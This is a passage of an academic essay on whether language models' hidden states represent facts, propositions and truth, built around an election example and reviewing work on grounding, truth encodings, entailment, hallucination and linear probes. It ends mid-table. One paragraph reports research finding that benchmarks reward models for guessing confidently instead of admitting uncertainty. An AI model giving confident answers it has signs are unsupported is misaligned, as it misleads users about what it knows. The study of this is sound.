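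Two readers objected in the comments on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper. One wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causal connections don't change this. But Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The other reader, Wojciech Kryszak, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He asked why an ordinary industrial controller wouldn't represent things too, since engineers also choose its internal states because they guide successful behaviour.

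A defender can accept that a thermostat represents temperature. A thermostat next to a hot lamp arguably misrepresents the temperature of the room, and saying so helps explain why the room stays cold. On this view, however, representation requires very little. It would be enough to refute the engineer's claim that vectors cannot represent facts about the world, but not to show that a chatbot knows who won.

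In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz argues that language models produce coherent text without any grounding in the world, and that human language works in the same way. On this view, words get their meaning from the way language generates more language, not from stating facts. "Trump won" leads both people and models to produce sentences about an inauguration.

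This would not help the engineer much, who relies on human readers to tell true output from false. If human language doesn't describe reality either, the contrast between those readers and the model disappears. Barenholtz also assumes that training on text leaves a model ungrounded, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny. And it is hard to see how a theory that mentions only the flow of text could explain error, since a detailed false report of a Harris victory would generate further text as easily as a true report of her defeat.

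### Whether meaning needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a different argument, about the text that models produce. They hold that words used on a particular occasion mean something only if whoever produces them has certain intentions. They argue that language models have no such intentions and that their outputs are therefore meaningless.

In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes Sita means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. The listeners' interpretation would make it true, so Sita's intention must fix the meaning of "bat".

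They then extend the argument to all words. Any sound or mark could follow countless conventions, and a speaker has to intend to follow particular ones. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English. A speaker can have this intention without deliberate thought, for example if their concept of the animal explains their use of the word "bat".

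"Trump won" fits this argument well, because the words could be about 2016, 2024, a primary or a lawsuit. If a chatbot produced them with no context and no intention, nothing would settle which claim it had made. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs, so a chatbot could reliably inform its users about an election without, strictly speaking, telling them anything. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) compare two ways a person can arrive at a proposition that is true or false of the world, either by consulting and interpreting grounded content directly or by prompting a trained model and using its output. They reach the related conclusion that models get around the problem of grounding without solving it.

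If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot that invents a court case in an answer has not made a statement, so it has not stated anything false or misrepresented anything. They describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. A reader who interprets the sentence that way ends up with a false belief.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack the relevant intentions is less convincing than their bat example. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the equipment, so the vector cannot determine which is meant. This is true of the vector a model first looks up for a token, but not of hidden states. The hidden state at "bat" can be different after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket, and that difference can affect the words that follow. Since Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only that a concept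 explain the use of a word, they would have to show why such a state could not do so.

They also point out that transformers process brain scans and amino acid sequences in the same way as text, without any label for the kind of data. But nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are also much alike, and people still see and hear. What an unlabeled signal represents may depend on where it comes from and what the system does with it.

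The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to something just by belonging to a community that uses the word for it. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt it, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano. If she repeats the claim, it is false, because Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say that the words in a model's training text also have a history of meaningful use, which is enough for the model's words to refer. On their view, a model's output "Trump won" is about Trump and can be false, just as Lucy's claim about Peano was.

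Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Kripke thought that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do in order to borrow its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention would have to be very slight and need not be conscious. They know of no clear argument either way on whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a general intention to speak like everyone else would not settle which kind of bat Sita means.

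The aardvark example shows that something has to keep a name tied to its earlier use, but this need not be an intention. The aardvark's owner breaks the tie by giving the name a new use. Pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, discourages new uses because it penalises the model whenever its predictions depart from how people use the name. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore seem to have the better answer for names such as "Trump" and "Peano". Ambiguous words are harder because the community uses them in more than one way, and something in the model or its context has to determine which use applies.

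### Word statistics or facts

A sceptic can also argue that a model's internal states mirror only the statistics of words. "Paris" often occurs near "France", and "Warsaw" near "Poland". A network that captures these patterns could end up with vectors whose arrangement matches the relation between countries and their capitals, even if it represents only words.

Williams takes this possibility seriously, while arguing that language models might represent the world through structural correspondence. A structural correspondence matches internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In rats' brains, for example, certain cells are most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short way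 to a goal.

Williams requires a system to exploit the correspondence, because correspondences alone are easy to find. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain might by chance match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the frog would not represent the asteroids. Exploiting a correspondence means that later processing responds to the relation among the internal states, and that the system's success at its task depends on how well that relation matches the outside thing.

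Some evidence suggests that models respond to such relations. Williams describes experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who asked models for the capital of Poland and found that certain layers add a vector that changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while a model processed other prompts, "China" changed to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often only moved the right capital up the model's ranking. These results suggest that some models use a relation between vectors, but the relation could be between countries and capitals or merely between their names.

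To separate the two, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

Williams identifies a model's task from how it was trained. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the text, whether the text is true or false. In fine-tuning, people rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, and the training makes false answers less likely because they are false. So a model with only pre-training has the task of giving probable answers, but a fine-tuned model can have the task of giving true ones.

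Suppose officials had miscounted the votes in 2024, Harris had really won, and nobody had found out. "Trump" would still be the best prediction of what people write after "The winner of the 2024 election was". Giving that answer would be correct for the task of a model with only pre-training, but not for the task of a fine-tuned model.

A model with only pre-training might still represent the election result. Williams points out that such a model might represent real geography as a step towards predicting text. To write like someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capital and then choose a different one. Similarly, a model might use the real election result to predict what someone who denies it will write. An internal state of this kind could be wrong about the election even when the model predicts the text correctly.

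Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely heavily on fine-tuning, and the Kraków example shows a weakness in that argument. A human rater who hasn't heard about the move would reward "Warsaw" and mark down "Kraków". The reward depends on what raters believe, so a sceptic can say that fine-tuning selects internal states for tracking raters' opinions. Williams explains that a frog snaps at small black flying things, but selection gives it the task of catching flies or other food, because food helped earlier frogs survive. In fine-tuning, however, the rater's belief directly causes the reward, and the truth affects the reward only through that belief.

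A defender of the argument from fine-tuning can reply that raters usually believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland because it is, so the truth still helps to explain which answers get rewarded. This seems reasonable where raters are well informed. In mathematics and programming, developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. But a program can check an answer about an election only against a reference that someone took from the news. For "Trump won", the argument therefore depends on the news being reliable, as most people's knowledge of the result does.

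Williams proposes an experiment that could show whether a model's performance depends on its hidden states matching the real world or matching word statistics. Researchers would change the hidden states to improve each match separately, then compare the effects on performance. They would need cases where the real world and word statistics differ. For example, Australia probably occurs more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. For elections, they could use famous losers whose names appear in the news more often than the winners'. Williams describes one study that made hidden states match the real positions of cities better or worse, but it did not compare this with changing the match to word statistics.

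### Where a proposition could be

Even if a model has states that refer to Trump and to winning, it might have nothing that combines them into the claim that Trump won. In a June 2025 conversation with Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that in neural network models "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". He thinks they contain only blends of things that tend to occur together, and that this is why they hallucinate.

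Mácha (2026) develops this remark in *Language Without Propositions*. A proposition is a whole claim that can be true or false, unlike a single word. Mácha argues that a system must represent truth to avoid stating falsehoods, and that this requires representing propositions. Since language models represent meaning token by token, Mácha concludes that they cannot adequately represent truth. This is the "truth representation problem". Mácha distinguishes it from the "truth source problem", which is that neither training text nor users' prompts reliably mark what is true. Solving one would not solve the other. For example, a model trained only on true sentences could still combine their words into false ones.

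This is a philosophical version of the no-truth-marker reading, and it is in tension with the claim that outputs are meaningless. Mácha objects to Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model could combine properly grounded words into a false proposition. That is true, but an output that expresses a false proposition has content. The objection therefore gives us reason to doubt that the model can tell which propositions are true, but no reason to doubt that it can represent them.

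Mácha's evidence includes attempts to edit facts in a model. In a study by De Cao and colleagues, a model gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia". After they corrected this to "Windhoek", the model became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Mácha infers that a fact has no place of its own in the network, so changing one fact distorts others. As a remedy, Mácha proposes giving each "atomic" proposition its own vector. The truth of one atomic proposition, in Mácha's sense, does not depend on the truth of any other.

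These editing failures don't show that nothing inside a model corresponds to a proposition. Mácha even accepts that models represent atomic propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. That spread makes facts hard to edit one at a time, but a model could still have information about who won and use it when someone asks.

The remedy would also work poorly for elections. "Trump won the 2024 election" and "Harris won the 2024 election" cannot both be true, so they aren't independent and neither is atomic in Mácha's sense. A system that learns the first should be able to reject the second without being separately taught to. Mácha takes the idea of atomic propositions from Ludwig Wittgenstein's early work and acknowledges that Wittgenstein later gave it up, after finding that seemingly simple propositions could exclude one another.

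A space with $n$ dimensions can contain at most $n$ linearly independent vectors, meaning vectors none of which is a weighted sum of the others. This limit is another problem for Mácha's suggestion that vectors suit independent propositions because they are independent of one another. Twenty years of regular elections to the US House of Representatives, with 435 seats every two years, produce 4,350 results. The hidden states of the smallest Llama 2 model have 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors for those results could not all be linearly independent.

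David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, is more optimistic. In a 2025 draft that Mácha criticises at length, he proposes that researchers explain AI systems through their propositional attitudes. These are relations to whole propositions, such as believing that Trump won, hoping that he won or thinking it probable. Chalmers counts representing a proposition for some purpose as such an attitude, and he doesn't require the system to be conscious. Finding which concepts are active in a model isn't enough, because "Trump beat Harris" and "Harris beat Trump" involve the same concepts.

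Chalmers uses radical interpretation, an idea from the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, to work out a system's attitudes. An interpreter starts without knowing what a speaker means or believes and works out both together. In Lewis's version, the interpreter can use facts about the system's internal physical states as well as its behaviour. On this approach, a model believes that Trump won if the best interpretation of its outputs and internal states includes that belief. The belief can be false, but Davidson thought that interpreters can recognise errors only against a background of mostly true and consistent beliefs. The assumption that a speaker has such a background is called the principle of charity.

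Mácha replies that language models hallucinate too often for charity to apply. On unreliability, Chalmers notes that people also give many wrong answers and that models are consistently right on many subjects. Chalmers has the stronger case, because Mácha gives no overall figure for how often models state falsehoods and grants that the most probable next word often makes the sentence true, as in "The capital of France is Paris". A model could invent court cases fairly often and still be right about most capitals, dates and presidents.

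Mácha also argues, mistakenly, that the middle layers of a network, where Chalmers expects to find propositions, come from editing and other changes after pre-training. Pre-training adjusts the weights in every layer, including the middle ones, and later training only modifies them. The side effects of editing are a reason to edit carefully, but they don't show that the middle layers cannot represent propositions.

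### From content to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world but leave it open whether they have beliefs. They review five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
- These states affect what the system does.
- Reasoning with them follows patterns familiar from everyday psychology.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
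- A process of selection gave them their ability to carry information.

They argue that language models satisfy all five conditions. These include the conditions emphasised by Williams and by Coelho Mollo and Millière, though Williams would require more than mirroring.

Their claim is about activations, a network's temporary states, and not about its weights. An activation can have truth conditions, so that it is true if Trump won and false if he lost. In the engineer's example, the activation for "Trump won the 2024 election" can have the same content in both worlds, while the weights make the model more likely to accept the sentence in one world than in the other.

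Belief requires more than a state with truth conditions. A novelist can represent a Harris victory in detail without believing it happened. Goldstein and Levinstein write that on nearly every theory, belief also involves dispositions to act. A chatbot that believed Trump won in 2024 would name him when asked who won, and would treat him as president when working out who could veto a bill in 2026. It could write a story in which Harris won, then go back to treating Trump as the winner. If it named Trump after one wording of the question and Harris after another, it might represent both results without believing either.

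Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on such dispositions inconclusive. They think whether models have them depends on whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. In their view, models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that belief and desire would require, but does not settle the question. They also mention that models may differ so much from known minds that there is no definite answer.

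Hattiangadi and Schoubye see the randomness in chatbots' answers as a sign that the answers don't express beliefs. Software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so asking the same question twice can produce contradictory answers. A person who knows the way to New York University might word the directions differently each time, but the directions would be the same.

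How damaging this is depends on the probabilities. If a model assigns 99% probability to answers that name Trump and 1% to answers that name Harris, two answers to the same question will conflict about 2% of the time ($2\times0.99\times0.01$). At 60% and 40%, they will conflict 48% of the time. The software picks at random in both cases, but the model seems to have no settled view only in the second. Even then, the conflicts may come partly from the method of picking answers, since someone who was 60% sure could say so rather than pick an answer at random.

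Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's content may also fail to match human concepts, because models learn so differently from people. Where people have the concept of winning an election, a model might have a state that tracks whom the press reports as the winner. The two would agree in almost every election but differ in a case like the undiscovered miscount. There, a person who believed that Trump had won would be mistaken, but the model's state would correctly represent what the press had reported.

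## What predicting text can teach a model about truth

A hidden state that tracks whom the press reports as the winner still depends on the election, because those reports depend on it. Through training, events affect what people write, that text affects a model's weights, and the weights affect its hidden states.

### How an election can change a vector

Let $s$ be the sentence "Donald Trump is the 47th President of the United States". We can write a model's hidden state for $s$ as

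$$h=f(s,\theta),\qquad \theta=A(D,r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the corpus (the training text) and $r$ for random choices such as the starting weights. Once a model is trained, $\theta$ is fixed, so $h$ for this sentence is fixed too, whatever the model's architecture.

Across models with different training text, the election can make a difference through $D$. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, describe a corpus as a mixture of writers with different beliefs. If $p(w)$ is the share of writers with beliefs $w$, a text $z$ has the probability

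$$p(z)=\sum_w p(w)\,p(z\mid w).$$

An election fits easily into this picture. The result changes how many writers believe that Trump won, which changes what they write.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the texts that complete "The winner of the 2024 US presidential election was" with either candidate's name use "Trump", and that 95% would have used "Harris" if she had won. A model that predicts its corpus well has to match these shares. The dot product of the context vector with the difference between the two names' vectors (Trump's minus Harris's) must then be about $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ in the first case and −2.94 in the second, by the formula for the odds between two next words. At least one of these three vectors must therefore differ between the two cases. Training could in principle change only the names' vectors, but the model uses them in every other sentence about the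 two people, and most of those predictions should stay the same.

The election has to make a systematic difference to how the vectors relate to one another, as it does to the dot product above. Showing that two models give the same sentence different vectors isn't enough, because different random starting weights would cause that even with identical corpora.

The corpus also sets an upper limit. If $E$ is the election result and $I$ measures how much information one thing carries about another, then

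$$I(E;\theta)\le I(E;D),$$

because the result can reach the weights only through the text. An undiscovered miscount that leaves no trace in the text leaves none in the weights. A model whose training cut-off fell before November 2024 can have no more information about the result than the polls and forecasts contained. For that model, the engineer is right even about the stronger version of the invariance reading. A search tool can still change the hidden state by putting a news report in front of the sentence.

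So a model's prediction of the winner's name can depend on who won. The engineer's example, however, is a finished sentence that already contains the name. For the model's hidden state to reflect the result, training would have to teach the model to check a claim it has just processed, but training rewards it only for predicting what comes next.

### Why checking a claim could improve prediction

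In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why predicting text could teach a model to distinguish true statements from false ones. Their "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to go on to write that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict the second claim better if it registers that the first is false.

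They worked out the benefit in a very simple artificial world. Every training example has four tokens: a subject, an answer, another subject and another answer. "Capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British" would be one example if each phrase were a single token. With probability $\rho$, both answers are correct. Otherwise, the program that generates the data draws both at random from a long list of $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible answers. One hidden yes-or-no variable, $T$, determines whether the whole example is reliable.

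Consider a model that has memorised all the correct answers and is about to predict the last token. Its loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that it gave to the token that actually follows. Take $\rho=0.8$ and a very long list of answers. A model that ignores $T$ does best by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and spreading the other 0.2 over the whole list. It loses 0.32 bits when the example is reliable and $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|+2.32$ bits when it isn't. A model that knows $T$ loses nothing in the first case and $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$ bits in the second. On average, knowing $T$ saves

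$$0.8\times0.32+0.2\times2.32\approx0.72\text{ bits}.$$

In general, the saving approaches the binary entropy of $\rho$ as the list of answers grows:

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

It is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are reliable. At $\rho=0.99$ it is only 0.08 bits, since there are few errors to anticipate. The model can infer $T$ from the first answer, because a wrong answer means the example is unreliable and a correct one is very unlikely to have come up by chance.

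This matters only if real text clusters in a similar way. Ravfogel and colleagues checked for this clustering in a collection of documents in which annotators had labelled events as having happened or not. About 2.09% of the event mentions they used were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same document were both certain-false would be 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

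This check shows that events a text presents as not having happened cluster together, but it gives little evidence about false statements. The labels come from Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*, who told annotators to judge events only by the text and to ignore outside knowledge. Ravfogel and colleagues treat an event as false if its label means that the text presents it as not having happened. In "Harris did not win the election", the winning would get this label although the sentence is true. Ravfogel and colleagues also call the documents news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from English Wikipedia, and about a third are about military conflicts.

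The clustering is also slight. On the reported figures, knowing the label of one mention removes about 0.0003 of the roughly 0.15 bits of uncertainty about another. In the artificial world, by contrast, the two answers are always reliable or unreliable together. The hypothesis is more plausible for the web as a whole, where a conspiracy forum and an encyclopaedia disagree about many things, but a sample of Wikipedia articles can't show that.

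### How a small network compares two answers

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a transformer with a single layer on the artificial data. To make it easy to inspect, they first studied a version in which every token had its own dimension and attention simply averaged over the tokens so far. The weights developed a regular pattern. A subject contributes its stored answer minus itself, and an answer contributes the subject it belongs to minus itself. After "capital of France, Paris", the sum is

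$$(\text{Paris}-\text{France})+(\text{France}-\text{Paris})=0.$$

After "capital of France, Rome", nothing cancels:

$$(\text{Paris}-\text{France})+(\text{Italy}-\text{Rome}).$$

If these four terms each have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, the leftover vector has length 2. In the trained network the terms have unequal weights, so a correct answer cancels only partly, but it still leaves a shorter vector than a wrong answer does.

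A linear probe can't separate the two cases by length alone, because the false examples surround the true ones. The next step, normalisation, makes them separable by dividing the whole vector by its length. Suppose the hidden state also has a component of length 1 that is the same in both cases. After the correct answer, the total length is 1, so this component stays at 1. After the wrong answer, the total length is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx2.24$, so the component shrinks to about 0.45. A linear probe can then separate the cases with a threshold of, say, 0.7 on this component.

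Normalised vectors all have the same length, so they can differ only in direction. In this network, the direction of a hidden state depends on whether a statement matches the stored answer, which bears on the engineer's claim about directions.

The same step changes the prediction. If the first answer is correct, the normalised vector extends further towards the stored answer for the second subject, so the network predicts that answer with more confidence. If the first answer is wrong, the simplified network gives equal scores to the stored answers for both subjects.

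In a version with all the weights trained, 512 subjects, 512 answers and $\rho=0.99$, learning happened in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, the network memorised the facts and gave the correct second answer a probability close to 1, even after a wrong first answer. A linear probe began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to give the memorised answer a lower probability after a wrong first answer. With 99.9% reliable examples, the separation emerged later. It did not emerge in this version when every example was reliable, so some errors in the training text helped the network learn to separate true examples from false ones.

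Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on simple English sentences paired by truth. They also tested Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text. When they asked it what language someone speaks, the right answer was about 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding a vector that pointed from the average false statement towards the average true one tended to raise the probability again. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't show that Llama developed the ability for the same reason or uses the same mechanism. A model could also learn from the false sentences that this particular text gives wrong answers.

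### True, or usual in the corpus

In these experiments, "true" means the usual answer in the training data, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. If they had swapped "Paris" and "Rome" throughout the corpus, the network would have learned the same mechanism and marked "Rome" as the true capital of France.

A network that learned to mark sentences as true when most relevant text agrees with them would mark "Trump won the 2024 election" as true. It would mark the same sentence as false if most writers in its training text had said that Harris won. Most writers say that Trump won because he did, so the marker still depends on the event. But if most writers share a misconception, the network will mark it as true.

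A further problem is that real falsehoods follow patterns. In the artificial world, wrong answers are random, so none is common enough for the network to store. But people who deny an election result tend to give the same wrong answer and to share other beliefs. A model could improve its predictions by storing both the right answer and the common wrong one, and working out which group is writing. Its hidden variable would then mark group membership, and the only reason to call one side "true" would be that the accurate group is larger or differs from the other in some other way. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their uniform random errors leave out the patterns in real falsehoods.

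This gives the sceptic a better argument than the one about direction, because training a model to predict text rewards it for matching reality only as far as the text does.

### Recovering meaning from what people write

A model might also learn how claims are related, even if it can't check them. "Trump won by two points" entails "Trump won", because the second is true in every possible world where the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that an ideal model of a corpus would contain information about entailment if the writers followed certain rules.

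Their simplest case has writers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. For any sentences $x$ and $y$, they prove that

$$x\text{ entails }y\iff p(xy)=p(xx),$$

where $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$. Anyone who says that Trump won by two points also believes that he won, so they are as likely to say "Trump won" next as to repeat themselves. If $x$ doesn't entail $y$, some writers who believe $x$ don't believe $y$ and will never add it, so $xy$ is rarer than $xx$.

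Real writers don't choose true sentences at random. The main proof therefore uses writers who try to be informative and brief. They avoid saying what their earlier sentences already imply. If $\$$ marks the end of a text, then for these writers

$$x\text{ entails }y\iff\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}.$$

Each side compares adding $y$ with stopping. The two sides are equal when $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself.

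These writers have to be sincere, but their beliefs don't have to be true. Even if everyone who wrote the corpus had false beliefs, a model could still learn from it that winning by two points entails winning. The proof is therefore about what sentences mean, and it could hold for an ideal model that had no information about who won.

It also assumes that the model assigns every text its exact probability. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would require about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about $10^{17}$. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimate for $yy$ accurate, since people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row.

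Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The test detected entailment well above chance on several standard collections of sentence pairs, but only after the researchers reversed the sign of the score, because entailed sentences were more probable than the theory predicted.

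They traced this to the assumption that writers avoid redundancy. In samples from Wikipedia, about 0.24% of sentences already followed logically from the five before them, and in a collection of news stories 1.88% did. They estimated that a writer who avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000 times. People repeat themselves to summarise, explain and emphasise.

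The reversal weakens the evidence somewhat. Similarity of topic alone could hardly produce the pattern in the original theory, where entailed sentences are unusually improbable, but it could more easily help produce the reversed pattern. Still, models that predicted text better generally did better on the reversed test, and sentences built with "and" and "or" followed the original theory. Both findings favour a real connection with meaning. The results suggest that predicting text teaches models something about entailment, though not in the exact way the proof describes.

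An earlier proof shows that text can also be insufficient for learning meaning. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned the dispute behind the octopus story into a question about computer programs. Programs often contain assertions, such as a line stating that a variable equals 3, and programmers usually write assertions that are true. Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner that can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can represent that value by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, finding the first one equal to its target and using that string's position.

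This fails for some languages in which an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose a program checks whether a number $n$ is less than $M$, and the text never reveals $M$. The learner asks about 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the answer is always yes. $M$ could be infinite or 1,000,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite value of $M$ fits all the answers so far, so the learner can't reach a representation guaranteed to be right in every context.

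The result concerns perfect understanding, so one mistake about an enormous number counts as failure, whereas people can understand a language and still make mistakes. If the learner knows an upper limit for $n$, it can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. In the proof, an expression's value can depend on the surrounding text but not on the state of the world, whereas who "the president" refers to depends on elections. Merrill and colleagues expect such dependence on the world to make learning harder, but say that they prove nothing about natural languages. Their result rules out a guarantee that text alone can always fix meaning exactly, but it is compatible with a model learning who won in 2024 from millions of reports.

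### Facts that appear only once

Most facts don't appear in millions of reports. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show why a model that predicts text well should sometimes make up false claims about such facts, even if every sentence in its training text is true.

If 20% of the statements in a corpus about people's birthdays concern a birthday that appears only once, a classic estimate due to Alan Turing is that about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern birthdays the corpus doesn't contain. A model that imitates the source well should produce new birthday statements about as often. But nothing in the corpus shows when an unlisted person was born, and only one of 365 possible dates is right, so nearly all of the model's new statements will be false.

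Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this to answers to questions. If $N$ is the number of training examples and $\mathrm{sr}$ is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{error rate}\ge \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

$|\mathcal{E}|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often things occur in the text, and training to predict text tends to keep $\delta$ small. With 100 million examples about birthdays and a share of 20%, the bound is about 18% minus $\delta$.

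The assumptions fit some facts much better than others. The answers must be arbitrary, so that known facts give no clue about unknown ones, and wrong answers must far outnumber right ones. Birthdays come close to meeting both conditions. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors there. Their original model also assumes that the world never changes and that training documents are independent of one another. Real corpora break both assumptions and also contain falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues expect to increase errors.

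The 2024 presidential result doesn't fit the assumptions either. It appears in a huge number of documents and can be inferred from other facts, such as who took office in January 2025. A small-town council race reported in one local paper is closer to the birthday case. But if the race had two candidates, there is only one wrong answer, so the formula above gives no useful bound, and a model that guessed would be right about half the time.

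It is less clear whether Kalai and Vempala's theorem explains invented court cases. They mention lawyers whom a court fined $5,000 for submitting cases that a model had made up. They argue that references to publications usually appear more than once in training data, so the theorem doesn't force a model to invent them, and they suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. The same probably holds for well-known court cases, so the theorem gives the engineer's opponents less support there.

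More data would not necessarily remove the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the same framework to prove that a model that produces any statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, also produce false ones, however large the corpus. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That assumption fails whenever a model can draw sound conclusions from what it has learned, such as inferring from Trump's win that Harris lost. They also note that the framework has "no *semantic* notion of truth", since it defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia could repeat one of Wikipedia's mistakes without hallucinating.

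The engineer claimed that a model that never hallucinated would generate no text and amount to a complicated search engine. Kalai and colleagues agree that avoiding errors involves a tradeoff, but their example of a system without hallucinations still answers questions, using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. That system is fairly close to a search engine, but a system could also answer from learned rules or well-documented facts and decline the rest. It would need a reliable sign of whether its training settled the question, which is a weaker requirement than a general test of truth.

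Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often reward models for ignoring signs of their own uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess at someone's birthday had a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They propose telling models that, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, so that answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. If they are right, a model that gives a false answer may still have had information about its own uncertainty, because its training may have taught it to guess anyway.

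## Reading places, dates and situations out of hidden states

A model can contain information that its answers don't reveal, so researchers also look for it directly in the hidden states. Places and dates are convenient test cases because questions about them have exact answers. If vectors held only information about how people use words, one might expect the vector for "Cairo" to be useless for locating the city.

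### How probes and interventions work

To build a probe for latitude, researchers run thousands of place names through a finished model and save the hidden state for each name at one layer. They put these in a table $A$ with one row per name, and the true latitudes in a list $y$. The probe is a list of weights $w$, one for each number in a hidden state, and its guess for a name is the weighted sum of the numbers in that name's row. Ridge regression, a common method for quantities like latitude, chooses the weights that minimise

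$$\lVert y-Aw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The language model's own weights do not change.

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few thousand names even if their hidden states contain nothing about latitude. Researchers therefore score it on names that they kept out of its training. The usual score is

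$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the probe's guess for name $i$ and $\bar y$ is the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does no better than guessing the average every time scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

A high $R^2$ on new names shows that a weighted sum can extract information about latitude from the hidden states, but not that the model uses this information. A probe might also be able to count the vowels in a name from its hidden state, even if nothing later in the network depended on that count.

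Changing the part of the hidden state that the probe reads is a stronger test, because it can show whether the model uses the information. Careful researchers also make a change of the same size in a random direction for comparison, because almost any large change will affect the output.

### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on six large sets of names and headlines. They gave Llama 2 models each name, usually with no other text, and took the hidden state at its last token. The table shows how well the probes did on items they weren't trained on.

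| Items | Number | The probe predicts | $R^2$, 7-billion-parameter model | $R^2$, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
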